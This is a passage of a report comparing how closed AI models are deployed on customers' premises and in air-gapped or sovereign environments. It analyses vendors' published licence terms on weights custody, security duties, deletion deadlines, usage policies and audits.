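# Security terms for closed AI models run on premises, in sovereign environments and on classified networks

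## Where closed AI models run outside the developer's own service

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are all closed. Most customers use them over the internet, sending prompts to a data centre that the developer or a cloud company runs. Banks, law firms, ministries and armed forces often cannot send their data this way, because a law, a regulator or a secrecy rule forbids it. For them, developers have begun to place closed models in buildings, clouds and networks that the developers do not control. An organisation that contracts to run a closed model this way is called the licensee, or the customer.

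Customers want to keep their prompts inside their own systems, work without outsiders watching, and ensure that nobody abroad can switch the system off. Developers want to keep control of the weights, because they cannot recover a stolen copy, and to know what people do with the model. Meeting more of one side's demands usually means meeting fewer of the other's. Most of the contracts are secret, so the public record consists mainly of product pages and announcements in which one party describes its own offer.

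### What a copy of the weights lets its holder do

A trained model is a set of large files. xAI has published the weights of one of its older models, *Grok 2*, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the download page, the user downloads 42 files totaling about 500 GB, installs a freely available program, SGLang, and starts a server. xAI takes no further part. The model has 269.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), which at two bytes each come to roughly the stated size. A one-gigabit office line could carry the files in a little over an hour. The hardware is the expensive part. The page names a Dell server with NVIDIA H100 processors, which any large company can buy.

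An encrypted copy of a model is useless without the key, but anyone with a readable copy can run the model without its developer. They can also leave off the safety stack, meaning the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a model, and retrain the model to weaken the refusals it learned.

Ordinary hosted access rules this out, because the customer never receives the files. The developer keeps the weights on machines it trusts, runs requests through its safety systems, decides which version of the model answers, and can close accounts. If its privacy terms allow, it can also check logs when it suspects misuse. A cloud company can take over some of that control even when the customer only rents access. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two services available to customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic operates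 the Claude Platform, and the data leaves AWS's boundary. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for renting models, AWS processes the data and keeps it inside that boundary.

### From a rented region to a government's own computer

The closest arrangement to the developer's own service is a commercial cloud region dedicated to one country or one group of customers. The developer entrusts its weights to the cloud company, a business partner with a large security staff, and the customer still reaches the model only through an interface. Developers already routinely use shared commercial clouds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 5.5 arrived and Grok 4.6 became generally available in Google's cloud in September 2026, and OpenAI (2026) offers its Astra model through Bedrock.

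An accredited government cloud works in much the same way, except that a government has formally approved it for data up to a stated sensitivity level. At the higher levels, staff need security clearances, and a developer whose engineers lack them cannot see the logs.

In the next arrangement, the machines are in the customer's building, but the vendor's staff still run them. AWS sells this as AI Factories. The customer supplies the room and the electricity. AWS supplies the racks, with its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA's GPUs (the processors that run AI models), and needs three to six months to set them up. According to AWS, only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure, though it will agree to limit local staff by nationality or clearance. Prompts and answers can stay on site, but users reach the factory through the console of an ordinary AWS region, where it appears as one more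 zone. The customer doesn't have to negotiate a separate agreement with each model's developer. AWS advertises this as a convenience, but it also places AWS between the developer and the people who use its model.

Google Distributed Cloud, Google's product line for customers' own sites, comes in a connected form and an air-gapped form, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. For the connected form, Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud specifies the server down to its network cards and sends a technician to install the software. The whole deployment runs on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, so a complete Gemini model is on hardware the customer owns. Google protects the model with encrypted memory and a constant remote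 check, and the model shuts down if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes.

Such a check cannot reach an air-gapped machine. For air-gapped deployments, Google supplies purpose-built hardware itself, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). Google appears to let customers own the hardware only where it can keep checking on it.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, publicly offers installations that the customer's staff operate instead of its own. Under Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer buys the servers, sets up the drivers and runs containers (packaged software) that hold the model, the program that serves it and a framework for training it further. Cohere provides guidance and support, and the model can run with no outside network connection. The customer can also run the containers in its own isolated section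 of a public cloud. Neither this overview nor Cohere's *Deployment Options*, which extends the offer to air-gapped sites, describes a remote check like Google's. This suggests that the secrecy of the weights depends much more on the customer's promises in the licence than it does with Google.

The arrangement furthest from the developer's own service puts the model's weights on a computer that a government owns and runs. OpenAI did this at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

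The table compares these arrangements. The details in the first two rows and the last depend on individual contracts, so those entries describe how such arrangements usually work. The other rows follow the vendors' documentation where it covers the point, and "not stated" means that the product overviews don't identify a holder.

| Arrangement | Physical custody | Who administers the machines | Who holds the keys to the weights | Who sees the logs |
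|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated region of a commercial cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or developer, as they agree | Customer for its own account; cloud company for operations; developer if the terms allow |
| Accredited government cloud | Cloud company, at approved sites | Cloud company's approved staff | Cloud company or developer, as they agree | Government customer and approved staff |
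| AWS AI Factory on the customer's site | Customer's building, AWS's machines | AWS staff only | Not stated | Customer for its own account; AWS for operations |
| Google air-gapped | Customer's site, Google-supplied machines | Google sells it as fully managed; the operator depends on the contract | Not stated | People inside the isolated network |
| Google connected | Customer, on its own hardware | Google for the software, customer for the hardware | Not stated | Customer; Google's monitoring service also receives performance metrics |
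| Customer-operated (Cohere on premises) | Customer | Customer | Not stated | Customer |
| Government's own computer | Government | Government | As agreed, but the running model needs a key on site | Government |

The column on keys has the least information. AWS writes at some length about encryption keys, including keys that a customer keeps outside AWS, but those keys protect the customer's data. Its Nitro System, a hardware layer built so that AWS staff cannot log in to the machines or read their memory, is also meant to protect the customer from AWS. AWS's published material describes no comparable protection for the developer against the customer, beyond the rule that customers do not administer the machines.

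Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) promotes on-site Gemini as a flat licence per server, which staff can use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs", but that phrase is about billing by use rather than logging. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention that Google's Cloud Monitoring service collects metrics from the installation, so Google can learn something about how the machine is running without learning what anybody asked it.

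### What each developer offers in late 2026

In 2025, customers had few closed models to choose from for use on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Google's model as the first proprietary frontier model available on premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment of their latest models.

Anthropic's position changed in December 2026. AWS (2025) had launched AI Factories a year earlier, and EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reported the addition of Claude on December 1. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes the offering as available now to regulated industries. AWS quotes businesses in support, including Forlex, a Brazilian legal software company whose clients owe strict confidentiality.

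It is less clear whether OpenAI's closed models run on customers' premises. AWS lists "Anthropic Claude and OpenAI models" for AI Factories, with all the computation inside the customer's data centre, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes both as frontier models that are "becoming available". But AWS's product page names no versions, and the OpenAI models could be ones whose weights are public, such as the gpt-oss family covered in Microsoft's *OpenAI's open source model gpt-oss on Azure AI Foundry*. Business Quarter's use of "frontier" makes a closed GPT model likely, though AWS does not commit to one on its page.

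Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry Local, which runs models on a customer's own hardware, without a connection if necessary. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) announced support for large models on Foundry Local for "qualified customers" but named no closed model. Microsoft's earlier gpt-oss announcement described Foundry Local as a way to bring open-source models to customers' devices. Neither announcement supports assuming that Foundry Local includes OpenAI's closed GPT models, even though Microsoft is OpenAI's longest-standing cloud partner.

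For xAI, the evidence comes from announcements at one trade show in May 2026, where Dell and NVIDIA called Grok's developer SpaceXAI. Dell (2026) described Grok as deployable "fully on-premises or in a hybrid approach", and Dell's account of the keynote described it as available. NVIDIA, however, said that SpaceXAI "will" bring its latest models to Dell's machines, with encrypted memory protecting the weights. It is safer to read these announcements as an offer than as proof that a customer is already running Grok on its own premises.

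Cohere's models can run anywhere from its own hosted service to air-gapped machines. Mistral, the French developer, appears in Dell's announcement only as the partner in a ready-made package for AI agents. NVIDIA lists Mistral Small 4 among the open models for Dell hardware, so neither company's announcement shows that Dell's customers get a closed Mistral model.

### Whether OpenAI's deal with Dell delivers weights

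At the same show, OpenAI and Dell announced a partnership under a headline about bringing Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and reviewing software, to "on-premises enterprise environments". The headline is easy to misread, because the announcement does not mention delivering weights or running a GPT model on Dell's hardware. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Codex "will connect with" the Dell AI Data Platform, where companies store and organise their own data. The two companies would also "explore" how Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and "other API-based solutions" could work with Dell's AI servers. An API is an interface through which one program calls another, in this case OpenAI's hosted service.

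In an article on the keynote, Dell (2026) went further than OpenAI and described the partners as "building an on-premises solution based on OpenAI Codex". But the same sentence describes the solution as "connecting GPT and GPT-Codex models via the Dell AI Data Platform", which is consistent with a link to models that run elsewhere. Dell's formal press release kept to OpenAI's more careful wording.

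OpenAI's *Service terms*, published in full and updated on November 13, 2026, are consistent with this. They let customers install OpenAI software on their own systems, but only to use with OpenAI's services or to connect to them. A private agreement could differ, but on the published evidence, the Dell partnership delivers software that accesses the customer's data and calls a model that OpenAI still hosts. This may be enough for a bank that only wants its agent closer to its files, but it would not satisfy a customer whose prompts must never leave its premises.

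### How far on-site models trail the newest ones

Customers who run a closed model on their own hardware may not get the best one. Only Google's documents allow a proper comparison. In June 2026 Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, as the only supported model for the connected product. The model could handle 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported the same generation on the platform in August 2025, when the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was also available.

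Google's announcements covered newer models than its manual did. In April 2026 Sambi reported that the latest Gemini Flash models were in preview for connected customers, and in May Dell named Gemini 3 Flash. The manual and the announcements can both be accurate because they concern different machines. The manual prescribes Dell's XE9680 server with H200 GPUs, while the announcements are about NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, in Dell's case inside the XE9780. A customer that bought early may have stayed on the older model.

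Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on Google's cloud on October 13, 2026, with a context window of just over a million tokens, eight times the size listed in the on-site manual. On November 23, Google Cloud added Gemini 4 Neon to CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing security flaws in code. Both models were a full generation ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent on-site model that Google's partners had named, and even further ahead of those in the manual.

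Google's sources conflict on whether its air-gapped product includes Gemini. Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini was available on the product and that the US government had authorised the product for Secret and Top Secret work. But in June 2026, Google Cloud's model list for the product, *Available Generative AI models*, contained only two models, both of them embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. The list is probably out of date, but a buyer would want Google to confirm in writing which models are available.

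Public sources do not show how large the gap is for the other developers. AWS's product page does not list the versions of Claude or GPT in an AI Factory, and the Dell announcements do not give a version of Grok.

Google does not explain the lag in these documents. Part of it could be logistics, since somebody has to certify each new model on fixed hardware and, for an isolated site, carry it in. Theft risk could be another reason, because a developer loses less if a thief copies last year's small model than this year's flagship. AI Factories may have a shorter lag, because AWS builds them from the same equipment as its ordinary regions and runs them with its own staff. AWS still works with the developers of closed models to validate and enable each one before a customer can use it.

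## What published licences require customers to do with the weights

When a customer's own staff run the machines, the developer depends heavily on what the customer has promised. Four developers publish the full text of their standard terms for products installed on a customer's systems. Google has service terms for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Mistral AI (2026) has additional terms for products on customers' infrastructure, in force since March 25, 2026. Cohere last updated its Client License Agreement, for customers that buy through a resale partner, on July 20, 2026. OpenAI covers "Licensed Materials" in one clause of its November 2026 service terms. Large customers can negotiate different terms, and private order forms fill in some of the details.

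The texts have different purposes. Google's terms cover an entire isolated cloud, from databases to translation. Mistral's terms supplement a main agreement that grants the licence. OpenAI's clause may not concern models. Where the table has "no rule", another part of the customer's contract may contain a rule.

| | Google, air-gapped cloud | Mistral AI, customer infrastructure | Cohere, sales through partners | OpenAI, Licensed Materials |
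|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the licence | Software for the subscription term; generative foundation models only as a Google-operated service | Main agreement and order form decide | Internal business use; Cohere can revoke it | Use with OpenAI's services, or to connect to them |
| Who may touch the weights | A reasonable number of people who deploy or maintain the service | No rule | Employees and contractors may use the products; no separate rule for administrators | No rule, and no mention of weights |
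| Digital controls | "Reasonable" measures, with six examples | None listed; configuration advice is optional | None listed; client solely responsible | None listed |
| Physical controls | "Reasonable" measures, with four examples | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Copying | As use requires, plus a reasonable number of back-up and archive copies | No limit stated | No limit stated; no distribution to third parties | Allowed on the customer's systems; no redistribution |
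| Updates | Within 30 days of notice, unless Google operates the site | No duty to install | No deadline; partner may end support for versions more than two updates old | No duty to install |
| Permitted locations | Hardware under the agreement, or customer systems that Google approved in writing | Customer infrastructure, as the order form provides | Not from seven listed countries | Systems that the customer manages, including private clouds |
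| Deletion at the end | All copies; no deadline | No rule | Within five calendar days | All copies, permanently, upon termination |

### Google's Designated Persons

Google has the most detailed rules. The customer must limit access to the software and models to "a reasonable number of employees or agents" who need it to deploy or maintain the service, whom Google calls Designated Persons. An engineer who replaces a failed server qualifies, but an official who only sends prompts to the model does not, because that work doesn't require access to the model's files. Google's terms set no maximum number and do not require the customer to name these people or check their backgrounds.

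The customer must also take reasonable digital measures so that nobody else can copy, download, back up, overwrite or modify the files. Google's examples are access controls, access logs, limits on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls and intrusion detection. The customer must take similar measures to control physical access to the machines and to any storage media that hold the models. Examples include secured rooms, building surveillance, rules for registering and escorting guests, and tracking who has custody of the equipment. Custody tracking is useful because disks in data centres fail regularly, and a technician who takes one away may be carrying part of a model.

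These measures mostly keep outsiders away from the files. A Designated Person may copy them, and the access log will show it only afterwards. Google's examples don't include encrypting the stored files, requiring two people to approve a copy, or capping how much data can leave the network, any of which would hinder a dishonest administrator. The lists are open-ended, so Google could argue that a particular site needed such controls, but a customer could adopt every example on both lists and still have none of these controls.

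### Why Gemini falls outside the licence

In addition to these promises, Google protects its most valuable models by operating them itself. It offers the generative foundation models in its air-gapped agent platform, formerly called Vertex AI, only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". Customers receive the models as a service, with no licence to them. They may only access the models through Google's API and may not download any part of them. This clause overrides anything in the terms that conflicts with it.

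The contract determines who runs an air-gapped Google site, but the service terms allow generative models only in a "Google-Operated Solution". Under the standard terms, a ministry that wants only its own administrators to run the site can therefore have Google's isolated cloud, but not Gemini on it. The service terms leave the definition of "Google-Operated Solution" to the customer's main agreement, so they do not show whether Google could use a local contractor for the work.

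Google added the restriction some time after June 2024. The terms that Google (2024) published that month contained the Designated Persons rule and the same two lists, but did not treat generative models differently. They let customers use Google's models only within its services and software, and forbade sharing them with third parties. In April 2024, Google (2024) listed text recognition, speech-to-text and translation as the ready-made AI services on the air-gapped product. Google apparently wrote the security duties with such models in mind. When it later added generative models, it left the duties almost unchanged and withheld the licence instead, which suggests that it did not consider the duties enough to protect Gemini.

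The duties cover the translation and speech models, as well as any fine-tuned model that a Google service lets the customer export, which Google licenses as software. As worded, they also cover Gemini, because Google applies them to every model that it trained and has not openly released. Google operates the machines, so the customer has little say over access controls and logs. But the customer controls the building, so it has to lock the room, escort visitors and account for the disks. The permission to make back-up copies applies only to software, so the customer has no right to back up Gemini.

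### Cohere and Mistral leave the controls to the customer

Cohere makes the client "solely responsible" for its own environment and that environment's security. The client therefore bears the blame for a break-in, but Cohere lists no digital or physical controls for preventing one. The client's duty to protect the weights comes from the confidentiality clause, under which Cohere's products are confidential information that the client must "protect and keep confidential".

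The one exception concerns North, Cohere's platform for AI agents. A client may install it only in an environment that meets Cohere's minimum requirements, which Cohere supplies privately and which may include security controls. For models, though, the requirements in Cohere's *Private Deployment* are about compatibility: the type and number of GPUs, the connections between them, and the software and driver versions.

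Cohere applies stricter security internally than it requires of its customers. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, published in February 2025, describes multifactor authentication, role-based access, and access granted only when staff need it, with even tighter restrictions on unreleased weights. Cohere aligns its security programme with SOC 2 Type II, a widely used auditing standard for service companies, but its client agreement doesn't require customers to do the same.

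The framework covers private deployments in less detail. Cohere has outside testers attack its containers before significant releases, and it supplies updated containers when customers find vulnerabilities. It has no access to a private customer's computing environment and expects these customers to monitor use themselves. In a table of risks at each stage of a model's life, Cohere lists model theft under data preparation and training but not under deployment, which is when private customers receive the files. The deployment risks it lists include misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Omitting theft there is consistent with the licence, since in both documents Cohere treats the security of an installed model mainly as the customer's responsibility.

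Cohere also has less to lose from a leak than a developer that keeps all its models closed. According to TechIntelPro, it released the weights of its Command A+ model under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and use them. Protecting weights matters only for the models Cohere has not released openly.

Mistral advises customers on how to configure their systems, but its additional terms call this advice "recommendations only" and make the customer solely responsible for the configuration. Mistral's main commercial terms of September 2026 provide the recommendations "as is" and hold the customer solely responsible for anything done in connection with its infrastructure, according to excerpts reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The additional terms mention weights only once, in the clause that requires customers to report suspected leaks.

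Customers that buy from a reseller or through a cloud company have more explicit duties. If a product gives them access to the weights, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) classify the weights as "highly confidential" and require customers to protect them at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity. Mistral also marks each copy, for example with a watermark, to trace leaks. The marking does not give Mistral access to the copy or stop a thief from running it. A direct customer's main agreement also has a confidentiality section, so the two groups' duties may differ less in practice than the published clauses on weights suggest.

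Mistral can also ask for specific controls through a separate set of duties concerning AI laws, which its March 2026 terms incorporate. The version in Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", the European Union's category for the most capable general-purpose models. A customer that uses one must, on request, reasonably cooperate in implementing security or safety measures against those risks. Mistral doesn't list the measures, so a customer can't know before signing what it may have to install.

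### What "reasonable" measures demand

Google asks customers for reasonable measures but doesn't name a standard they could show a certificate for, such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. After a loss, a judge or arbitrator would therefore have to decide whether the customer's measures were reasonable, probably by asking what similar organisations do, what better protection would have cost and how much harm was foreseeable. The two sides may disagree most about the harm, because a law firm may think of the model as office software with an annual fee, while the developer may think the weights are worth more than the firm.

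Suppose such a firm keeps a closed model on servers in a locked room, with cameras, a guest register, a firewall and access logs. It has banned portable drives in writing but left the servers' ports working. One of its three administrators copies the model to a drive over a weekend and sells it.

If Google had licensed the model as software, both sides would have a plausible reading of the terms. The firm could point to most of the measures on Google's lists. Google could reply that a ban nobody enforces is not a restriction, and that the customer must "ensure" that only Designated Persons have access, and the buyer of the stolen copy plainly is not one. The firm would answer that it had promised only reasonable measures, and that another clause on software requires only "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access.

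Mistral's reseller terms require a customer to protect the weights as carefully as its own secrets. If an administrator at a firm copies the weights but could have copied clients' merger documents just as easily, the firm has arguably met that requirement, however poor its security. Mistral partly closes this gap by also requiring at least the care that a reasonable person would take with information of similar sensitivity.

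Cohere's confidentiality clause has no such qualifier. The client must keep the products confidential, and on a literal reading it breaches the clause if the model leaks, whatever precautions it took. Cohere therefore prescribes less than Google but may hold the client to a stricter result. A customer cannot tell from any of the four texts whether it must disable ports or encrypt disks.

A careful customer would also want to test its defences. Google includes vulnerability scans among its examples. Mistral's reseller terms forbid any "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products, and ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions* reproduces the same ban from Mistral's main commercial terms as of May 2026. The customer can still test its own network and servers, but it would presumably need Mistral's consent to test the software that holds the weights. A bank that has to test all its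 critical systems would need to negotiate that consent before signing.

### OpenAI's clause and the idea of a standalone model

OpenAI defines Licensed Materials as software, packages, code, containers or other modules, delivered as source code, object code or data. Customers can install them on local machines or in a private cloud. Weights are data, and developers often ship models in containers. Some commentary in June 2026 suggested that the clause pointed to a standalone model that customers could run themselves.

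This is unlikely because the materials may be used only with OpenAI's services, and a model that never contacted OpenAI would seem to have no permitted use. OpenAI also considers the materials "a part of the Services", so running an installed model might count as using a service. But OpenAI includes that phrase to extend its disclaimers and liability limits to the materials, and it would be an odd way to announce a new kind of product.

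The omissions from OpenAI's clause are stronger evidence that it was not written for weights. The clause does not mention weights, and it has no rules on who may open the files, how to store them or what to do if somebody steals them. Google and Mistral address at least some of these points. OpenAI is unlikely to hand over its most valuable files on the terms it uses for a connector program. It can deliver weights under a separate agreement, as it did at Los Alamos, but the public clause does not show that OpenAI offers them to customers in general.

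### Copies, updates and locations

Google controls where its software goes more closely than the others do. A customer can install it only on hardware covered by the agreement or on its own systems that Google has approved in writing. When a partner sells a customer-operated installation, the customer normally has to download the software from Google rather than get it from the partner, so one fewer company holds a copy.

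Cohere restricts use of its products by country rather than by site. Clients may not access or use them from Belarus, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria, and Cohere can add to the list. Export law also imposes limits. Elsewhere, a client can choose any on-premises or private cloud environment that it owns or controls, and the agreement does not require Cohere to approve the site.

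Updates also affect the security of the weights, because an attacker can use a known flaw in the software around a model to reach the files. Google requires customers that run their own sites to install each new release within 30 days of notice. Staff at an air-gapped site may have to bring the release in on a portable drive, a type of device that Google wants customers to restrict. A sensible site would reserve a few drives for this purpose and track them. Cohere's clients can delay an update indefinitely, but the partner need not support a version more than two updates behind. Mistral's additional terms do not require customers to install new versions, and the section headed "Updates to Terms" covers only changes to the contract.

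### Fine-tuned models and reverse engineering

Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The fine-tuned model contains most of what the developer wanted to protect, so a thief who steals a bank's version has in effect stolen the original. The thief may also be able to recover some of the bank's data from the file.

Google distinguishes two kinds of customisation. The first is training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model. Google claims no ownership of an adapter that a customer trains, as long as it contains none of Google's existing intellectual property. The second is retraining the Google model itself, in which case Google owns the intellectual property in the result. The customer has sole use of the retrained model and Google may not access it, but the customer must delete it when the contract ends.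 A customer could keep its adapter, but it is of little use without the original model.

Mistral's reseller terms have a similar effect. The customer owns the developments it makes with permission, but it must destroy any customised product that combines them with Mistral's model. In both cases, the customer pays for training but can take only the data it started with to another supplier.

Cohere is less clear about whether clients may fine-tune its models. Its private deployment container comes with a fine-tuning framework, but the client agreement forbids clients to "Modify" the products, and its definition of modifications, which includes customisations, adaptations and derivative works, seems to cover fine-tuning. Yet a clause on copyright claims mentions "finetuning or Modifications" as if they were separate, and excludes claims that result from either from Cohere's protection. The agreement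 allows exceptions in the terms between the client and the partner, so a client that plans to fine-tune should get written permission in those terms.

Google, Cohere and Mistral all forbid reverse engineering. These bans make most sense for hosted customers, who can see only a model's answers. Google gives the example of using prompts to discover training data. Mistral's main commercial terms, in the ConductAtlas excerpt, forbid attempts to discover a product's "underlying components", including its weights. A customer that already has readable weights has nothing left to discover, but the ban could still prohibit it from unpacking a container to take out the model files. Mistral makes an exception where the law overrides the ban, and ConductAtlas notes that a European directive permits some reverse engineering to make programs work together.

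A customer could also copy a model's abilities without using its files, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Google forbids using its models' output to create or improve similar models. Cohere forbids using its models' output to build competing products or train large language models. When a model runs on site, only the hardware limits how many answers the customer can collect, so these rules matter more there than the bans on reverse engineering.

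### Deleting every copy within five days

When a contract ends, Cohere gives the client five calendar days to remove its products from the client's environment. Removing them from a single server is easy, but Cohere's installation process can leave copies in many other places.

Cohere gives the customer a licence key and a list of containers to download. *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains how to download a container image, the packaged file from which the model runs, and says the customer can replicate it "anywhere you want". For an air-gapped site, the customer downloads the image on a connected machine and copies it to a registry, which stores such images, inside the isolated network. This leaves copies on the connected machine, in the registry and perhaps on a portable drive.

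Each server that runs the model downloads the image from the registry and keeps a local copy so that the model can restart quickly. Stopping the model does not delete this copy. Cohere's sample commands set Docker, the program that runs the container, to remove the container when it stops, but the image remains on the disk. In a registry, deleting an image's name often leaves the underlying data in place until an administrator runs a separate clean-up job. If the customer gave the image several names, as the guide allows, staff have to find all of them.

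Deleting the model from backups is harder. If a firm backs up its servers every night and keeps each backup for 30 days, the last one containing the model will expire about 30 days after the firm removes the model from its servers, which is 25 days after Cohere's deadline. Some organisations protect themselves from ransomware by using backups that nobody can erase before a set date, so they could not meet the deadline. A disaster-recovery site, which stands ready to take over if the main one fails, adds another full set of copies, possibly on machines that are switched off.

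The customer can avoid most of this problem by planning ahead. Model files do not change from day to day, so it can keep one clean copy for recovery and leave the files out of routine backups. It could also encrypt each backup of the model with its own key and destroy the key when the contract ends. Cohere's agreement does not settle whether destroying a key counts as deletion, so a customer would want Cohere to accept the method in writing.

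Cohere's deadline applies to environments that the client owns or controls, so it might not cover a tape in an outside company's vault. The confidentiality clause does separately require the client to destroy, return or delete confidential information in its possession, but it sets no deadline.

Google requires customers to delete its models from the hardware, from their own systems and from any other system they can access, but its terms don't specify a number of days. Customers may make a reasonable number of back-up copies of Google's software during the contract, but must delete those too. Mistral's reseller terms allow seven days for deletion and cover customised models as well as the originals. Its additional terms for customer infrastructure contain no end-of-contract deadline. OpenAI requires customers to permanently delete the materials and all copies upon termination.

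None of these developers specifies a deletion method, so a customer cannot tell whether it may just delete the files or must overwrite or destroy the disks. They also make no exception for routine backups, though many commercial confidentiality agreements do. Under a strict deadline without that exception, customers may unintentionally break the contract or confirm a deletion they have not finished.

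### Mistral's usage policy stops at the customer's door

Some licences also restrict how customers use the model, since a licensee can keep the weights secure and still use it for something the developer forbids elsewhere. Google applies its prohibited-use policy to generative services on its air-gapped product. Cohere's clients must follow its usage policy wherever they run its models, and OpenAI extends the restrictions on its services to Licensed Materials.

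Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) expressly excludes from its scope products deployed on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, as well as Mistral's open models. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* reproduces the same sentence from the May 2026 version. Mistral reorganised the page in September 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) records that the scope did not change substantively.

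The exclusion removes some significant restrictions. On its own platform, Mistral forbids using its products to generate content related to weapons development, warfare or the operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water. It also forbids investment advice and medical diagnoses from people without qualifications. An army that runs a Mistral model on its own servers can use the model to plan operations without breaking this policy, but it is still bound by applicable law and any limits in its contract.

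Developers can also let customers switch off some safeguards. Mistral's reseller terms make customers who deactivate its output filters solely responsible for what the model then generates. Google's terms similarly make customers responsible for the output if they disable or modify its safety filters, where the service permits it. Neither developer promises in these terms to prevent that output.

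Mistral's November 2025 terms for customer infrastructure did not mention its usage policy, but the March 2026 terms require customers to follow it when they use models that generate audio, including cloned voices. The March terms also forbid impersonation, fraud and cloning a voice without explicit consent. The policy explicitly excludes customers' infrastructure, but the specific audio requirement would probably prevail over that general exclusion. The reseller terms contain the same audio clause and a broader ban on violating "any of our policies", which is difficult to reconcile with the exclusion. A customer that runs only text models on its own machines could reasonably conclude that the policy does not bind it.

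## What the developer can learn and do under the contract

Once a model runs on a customer's machines, the developer learns what happens to it mainly through the customer. Mistral AI, Cohere and Google rely on usage reports, incident notices, audits and, in Cohere's case, certificates that the customer has deleted the model. The table covers their standard published terms, and an order form or main agreement can add more.

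| | Mistral AI, customer infrastructure | Cohere, sales through partners | Google, air-gapped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage report | Every quarter, if the order limits usage | For each installed product, on Cohere's form; no interval stated | Main agreement decides |
| Incident notice | Immediately, for suspected or actual access or disclosure | No separate clause | "Promptly and without undue delay" after learning of a breach |
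| Notice before an audit | Ten business days | Ten days, in writing | Main agreement decides |
| Number of audits | One a year | No limit stated | Main agreement decides |
| Audit right ends | One year after the contract | One year after the contract | Main agreement decides |
| What the auditor may see | Relevant documents, premises and computer systems | Information that Cohere reasonably requests | Main agreement decides |
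| Who pays for the audit | Mistral, or the customer if the audit finds a breach | Not stated | Main agreement decides |
| Certificate of deletion | No clause | On request | No clause |

### What the usage reports count

Mistral AI asks for a detailed count of whatever unit the customer's order limits, such as seats, pages or nodes (machines). A customer whose order has no such limit doesn't have to report. The deadline is unclear because Mistral lists January 31, April 30, July 31 and October 31 as reporting dates but also asks for each report within five days of the end of the quarter. The published sentence on deadlines is still in square brackets, which suggests it may be unfinished. Customers send these reports to an email address that starts with "ar", presumably for accounts receivable, but report security incidents to the legal department.

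Cohere's clients fill in its form and send it to Cohere directly or through the resale partner. Cohere may not require them to include confidential information from their prompts or the model's answers. For North, its agent platform, Cohere charges some clients by named user and others by tokens per minute. Clients charged by tokens per minute pay for their peak use. If a client has bought 100,000 tokens per minute and reaches 130,000 once in March, it owes a fee for the extra 30,000 until the order ends.

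These figures show whether the customer has paid enough. They would not reveal a copied model, because a copy on somebody else's hardware adds nothing to the customer's count. Evidence of copying would be in file-access logs and records of attached drives and outgoing network traffic, which neither developer asks for in its usage report. The figures don't reveal forbidden uses either, because a seat count doesn't record what people use the model for. A token rate that stays near the limit every night might mean somebody is collecting answers to train a rival model, but a bank working through a backlog of documents would produce the same pattern.

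Cohere's contract lets it access, collect and store the client's prompts for several purposes, including checking that the client follows the licence and the usage policy. In a private deployment, Cohere would have to ask the client for them because it has no access to the client's systems. Mistral's terms mention statistics that Mistral compiles from usage events and performance metrics, but don't explain how this data would leave a customer's servers.

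### Google's "Reporting Verification" clause

Google's service terms for the air-gapped cloud apply the "Reporting Verification" provisions of the customer's main agreement to the customer's security duties. The exact wording of those provisions is uncertain. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a master agreement that Google uses for American public-sector customers, but neither its general terms nor its cloud platform schedule has a clause with that title.

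The best clue is in an older version of the service terms, from February 2024, which required customers to report in writing on their use of each software product, "as described in the Agreement", and to help Google verify the report if it asked (Google, 2024). Google also reserved the right to audit customers periodically. The current service terms contain neither passage. Google's *Looker (original) Terms of Service*, for its data analysis software, has a comparable clause under another title. Customers must report their usage within 30 days of a written request and help Google check the figures, which may include giving it access to records. No report is needed if Google's licence server can measure usage by contacting the software, which it could not do at an air-gapped site.

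"Reporting Verification" is therefore probably a duty to report usage and to let Google check the report. Google may also be able to extend it to the security duties and ask who a customer's Designated Persons are (the people allowed to handle the model files) or how the customer restricts portable drives. Whether Google can still send auditors depends on the main agreement, so a customer should read its audit terms before signing.

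### When a customer has to report a leak

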